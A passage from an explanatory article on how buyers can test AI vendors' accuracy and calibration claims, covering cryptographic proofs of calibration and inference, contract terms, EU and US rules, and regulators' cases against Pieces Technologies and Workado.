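But checking bins takes a lot of data. The loan test used 9,000 reference items, about 194 of them from the targeted group. A set of 500 would include only about 11. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 11 items scored at 0.80, the measured accuracy would differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average, by chance. To allow for that, the auditor would have to loosen the tolerance so much that the check could no longer detect the tampering.

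The running time and the amount of data exchanged depend on the size of the model. At the measured rate, all 9,000 loan items would take about an hour on a laptop, and the two parties would exchange 25 GB of data. The 4,741 face photographs would require 18 days and 6 TB. The image figures are partly estimates, but they make the method impractical for most image classifiers unless the auditor spreads the work over many machines or uses far fewer photographs.

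### What a pass leaves open

The proof covers only the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from that data, the tampering became much harder to detect. An auditor worried about handwritten claims therefore has to include plenty of them. In a version that takes fewer resources, the vendor supplies the reference data and keeps it hidden. The auditor then has to trust the vendor to choose the data fairly, although the proof was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

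Milder tampering is also harder to detect. In the mildest version on the loan data, the gap in the targeted bin was only 0.042. The lender would gain less from it, though, because the targeted applicants' scores then overlapped heavily with everyone else's. Models are often miscalibrated by accident, so a failed proof isn't evidence of bad intent.

For a buyer who wants flags, the more basic limit is that a proof of calibration doesn't show that the model tends to score its wrong answers lower than its right ones. Given a large enough sample, Model A from the first section would pass this proof at almost any tolerance, even though its scores are useless for flagging.

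A pass also provides no evidence about unfamiliar inputs. If the reference data contains no drone claims, the proof doesn't test them. If the auditor adds some, high scores on them would widen the gap in the top bins, but the result would hold only for drone claims.

Finally, the proof covers only the model in the envelope. To check that the same model is sorting its claims next month, the insurer needs a proof with each output, or at least with a random sample of outputs.

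### Can a vendor prove which model answered?

Researchers call such a proof verified inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing systems. Anyone can check a typical proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation and use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed for. zkLLM, an early system for language models, took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

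Proofs have since come to take much less computing time. In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, so a claim of 1,024 tokens would take about nine seconds. Checking the proof takes another 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The prover uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as normal serving.

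*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a similar multiple, 41 to 50, for a model with 32 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 US cents. That is more than 300 times what TypeSafe charges for Jev to read the same amount of text, but about 1% of the insurer's €8 review. The insurer could therefore afford proofs for a sample of its claims.

The harder problem is that both systems prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model, because a language model's usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. The vendor would have to serve that copy. On one standard text collection, Solberg found that the copy's first choice for the next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. A threshold that the insurer tested on the original model might not hold for the copy.

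FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't cover random sampling, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable covers sampling and longer texts, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the copy by proving randomly chosen pieces of the calculation the vendor actually ran. But the default settings are meant to catch cruder savings, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, and a vendor could skip almost half of the calculation on every response and still pass. The first version also leaves out token probabilities, so it couldn't show that a confidence score was genuine.

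Accepting weaker evidence can also reduce computing time. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation on Llama-2-7B in about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one on the same model. But the method relies on statistical rather than cryptographic assumptions, and its proofs contain some of the model's weights.

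*zkLLMPoT* (Xia et al., 2026) is probably the closest thing to a calibration proof for a large language model. It describes how a vendor can prove that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on text that an auditor chose. For most language models that objective is the log loss, which depends on the probabilities and not just on the top answer. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The result is an average over a passage of text, so it doesn't show whether the model's wrong answers to an insurer's questions get lower scores than its right ones.

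### Contract terms that make a claim testable

For most buyers, a contract will achieve more than cryptography. Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, advises small medical practices to get commitments in writing and to note what the vendor will not sign. This is one physician-executive's advice, but official guidance for public buyers is similar.

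In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on federal agencies' use and purchase of AI. The purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to test the systems they are offered where practicable, keep monitoring them, and have vendors give notice before adding new AI features. Under its companion, M-25-21, which covers uses with serious consequences for people, an agency that can't see inside a model must still test it, for example by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and getting results back. Querying the model is safer, because the vendor runs the test in the other method. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, have the parties record accuracy levels and metrics in an annex.

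These documents list topics and leave the numbers to the buyer. The insurer could fill them in like this:

| Term | What the insurer could write |
|---|---|
| Metric and population | The software accepts at least half of the claims received in the past three months, at a probability of 0.90 or more, and at least 95% of those go to the right team |
| Trial | The insurer tests 500 accepted claims that the vendor has not seen, with labels from two people who don't see the output, and the vendor may not keep the claims |
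| Raw scores | Every response includes the unrounded probability of each team and the exact model version |
| Unfamiliar inputs | An annex lists unsupported kinds of claim, the share of each that the software must flag, and a limit on false alarms |
| Changes | The vendor gives 60 days' notice and runs both versions on the insurer's probes, and the insurer may stay on the old version meanwhile |
| Remedy | The vendor pays a fixed sum for each error above the limit, and the insurer may leave without a penalty |

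The contract also has to say who bears the burden of proof. With 500 accepted claims, up to 16 errors support the 95% promise and 34 or more refute it. If the insurer can claim the remedy only after refuting the promise, it would be unable to do so in about three trials out of four when the software is right 94% of the time, which is below the promised rate. If the vendor gets paid only when the trial supports the promise, software that is right 96% of the time would fail in 78% of trials, even though it meets the promised rate. A larger sample helps both sides, as does agreeing to label more claims if the result is inconclusive.

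Labels are expensive, so the buyer and vendor might share the work of producing them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can use a vendor's help without trusting the vendor. In the simplest version, the insurer draws the claims, the vendor marks each output right or wrong, and the insurer rechecks a few at random. Suppose the vendor marks 97% of 2,500 outputs as right when only 95% are. At least 50 of the marks must be false, and if the insurer rechecks 149 outputs, it has a 95% chance of finding one. The insurer still has to collect all 2,500 claims. Couteau and colleagues proved that the vendor's help can reduce the number of outputs an auditor evaluates, but not the number of fresh samples the auditor needs.

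This method works only when the gap in dispute is more than twice the average rate at which the two sides honestly disagree on labels. If the insurer's and vendor's staff label 2% of claims differently, they can't use it to settle whether accuracy is 95% or 97%. The contract should therefore include written labelling rules and name someone to resolve disputes.

Chauhan wants the notice period for changes to cover the vendor's prompts, guardrails and reference sources as well as the model, because any of these can alter an answer. Chauhan also wants the buyer to be able to reconstruct the prompt, raw output and model version for a given case three years later. The insurer could then check whether the software had flagged a disputed claim and at what score.

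The contract needs to specify a sum for the remedy, because a refund may be worth almost nothing. At Jev's price, processing 10,000 claims of 2,000 tokens each costs a total of 84 cents a month. If accuracy on 8,000 accepted claims fell from 95% to 93%, the 160 extra errors would cost the insurer €16,000. A vendor that charges so little is unlikely to accept that liability, and a small customer has little power to insist. The insurer may have to assume it won't be compensated if the promise is broken and pay for its own random checks, or buy from a more expensive vendor that will accept the liability.

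The buyer should also compare the contract with the sales page. Chauhan warns that some vendors promote products as clinical assistants but describe them in the agreement as informational only. If a vendor advertises calibrated scores but disclaims all accuracy in its terms, the buyer can ask it to put the advertised wording in the contract.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on accuracy claims. Under Article 15, AI systems in uses the Act classes as high-risk must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, state how the system performs for specific groups of people. A buyer could use these declarations as a starting point for testing.

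But the provider still chooses the metric. Neither article sets a minimum figure or mentions confidence scores. A provider could declare an overall accuracy of 96% without stating whether the wrong 4% of outputs get low confidence scores. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect anomalies. Flagging doubtful outputs could help them do that, but the Act doesn't require it.

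These duties are also not yet in force. They start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The insurer might never benefit from them, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not routing claims to teams.

The US has no federal equivalent. The rule closest to requiring a flag is a July 2025 executive order, under which language models that federal agencies buy must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order doesn't specify how often a model must do so or how to test it, and the follow-up guidance of December 2025 relies mainly on documents from the vendor.

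For medical devices, "uncertainty" usually refers to how precisely a study measured average accuracy. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, which isn't binding, recommends that makers report performance with confidence intervals. A nurse can't use such an interval to tell whether the output for one patient's photograph is reliable. The rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs is binding, and it requires makers to warn users about factors that affect image quality. But it doesn't limit how many usable photographs the software may reject or how many unreadable ones it may accept, which were the two failures in Thailand and Punjab.

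Chauhan recommends comparing a device's clearance letter word for word with the marketing, because the cleared use is often narrower than the advertised one. Many products have no such letter. Software that takes notes during a consultation or summarises records generally falls outside device regulation, so no outside body has examined it.

None of these rules requires a vendor to supply a working uncertainty flag. But if a vendor advertises one, consumer protection law applies to the vendor's claims.

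### Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement to resolve allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements about its products (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The state considered the rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

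No ordinary hospital could have checked that figure. Supporting it at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations, by the formula for error-free samples. Someone would have to read every summary, and the result would depend on what counts as "severe".

The settlement deals with the second problem. Pieces must either explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. National Law Review reports that Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, and the state can end it early. It binds only Pieces, but a buyer elsewhere could ask another vendor for the same explanation and outside audit.

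The other case concerns Workado, which sold a classifier that labelled text as written by a person or by AI, and claimed it was over 98% accurate. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that the developers of the underlying model had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Customers were in effect sending it out-of-distribution inputs, and had no reason to suspect this from the advertised accuracy.

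The final order, which the commissioners approved 3–0, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, according to the FTC. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The FTC also proposed that Workado post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order doesn't require the detector to reach any particular accuracy or to flag text it can't classify.

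Unlike the Pieces figure, this one could easily have been checked by a customer with 20 texts of known origin. A detector that is right 98% of the time would make three or more errors in fewer than 1% of such tests, while one that is right 53% of the time would almost always make at least three.
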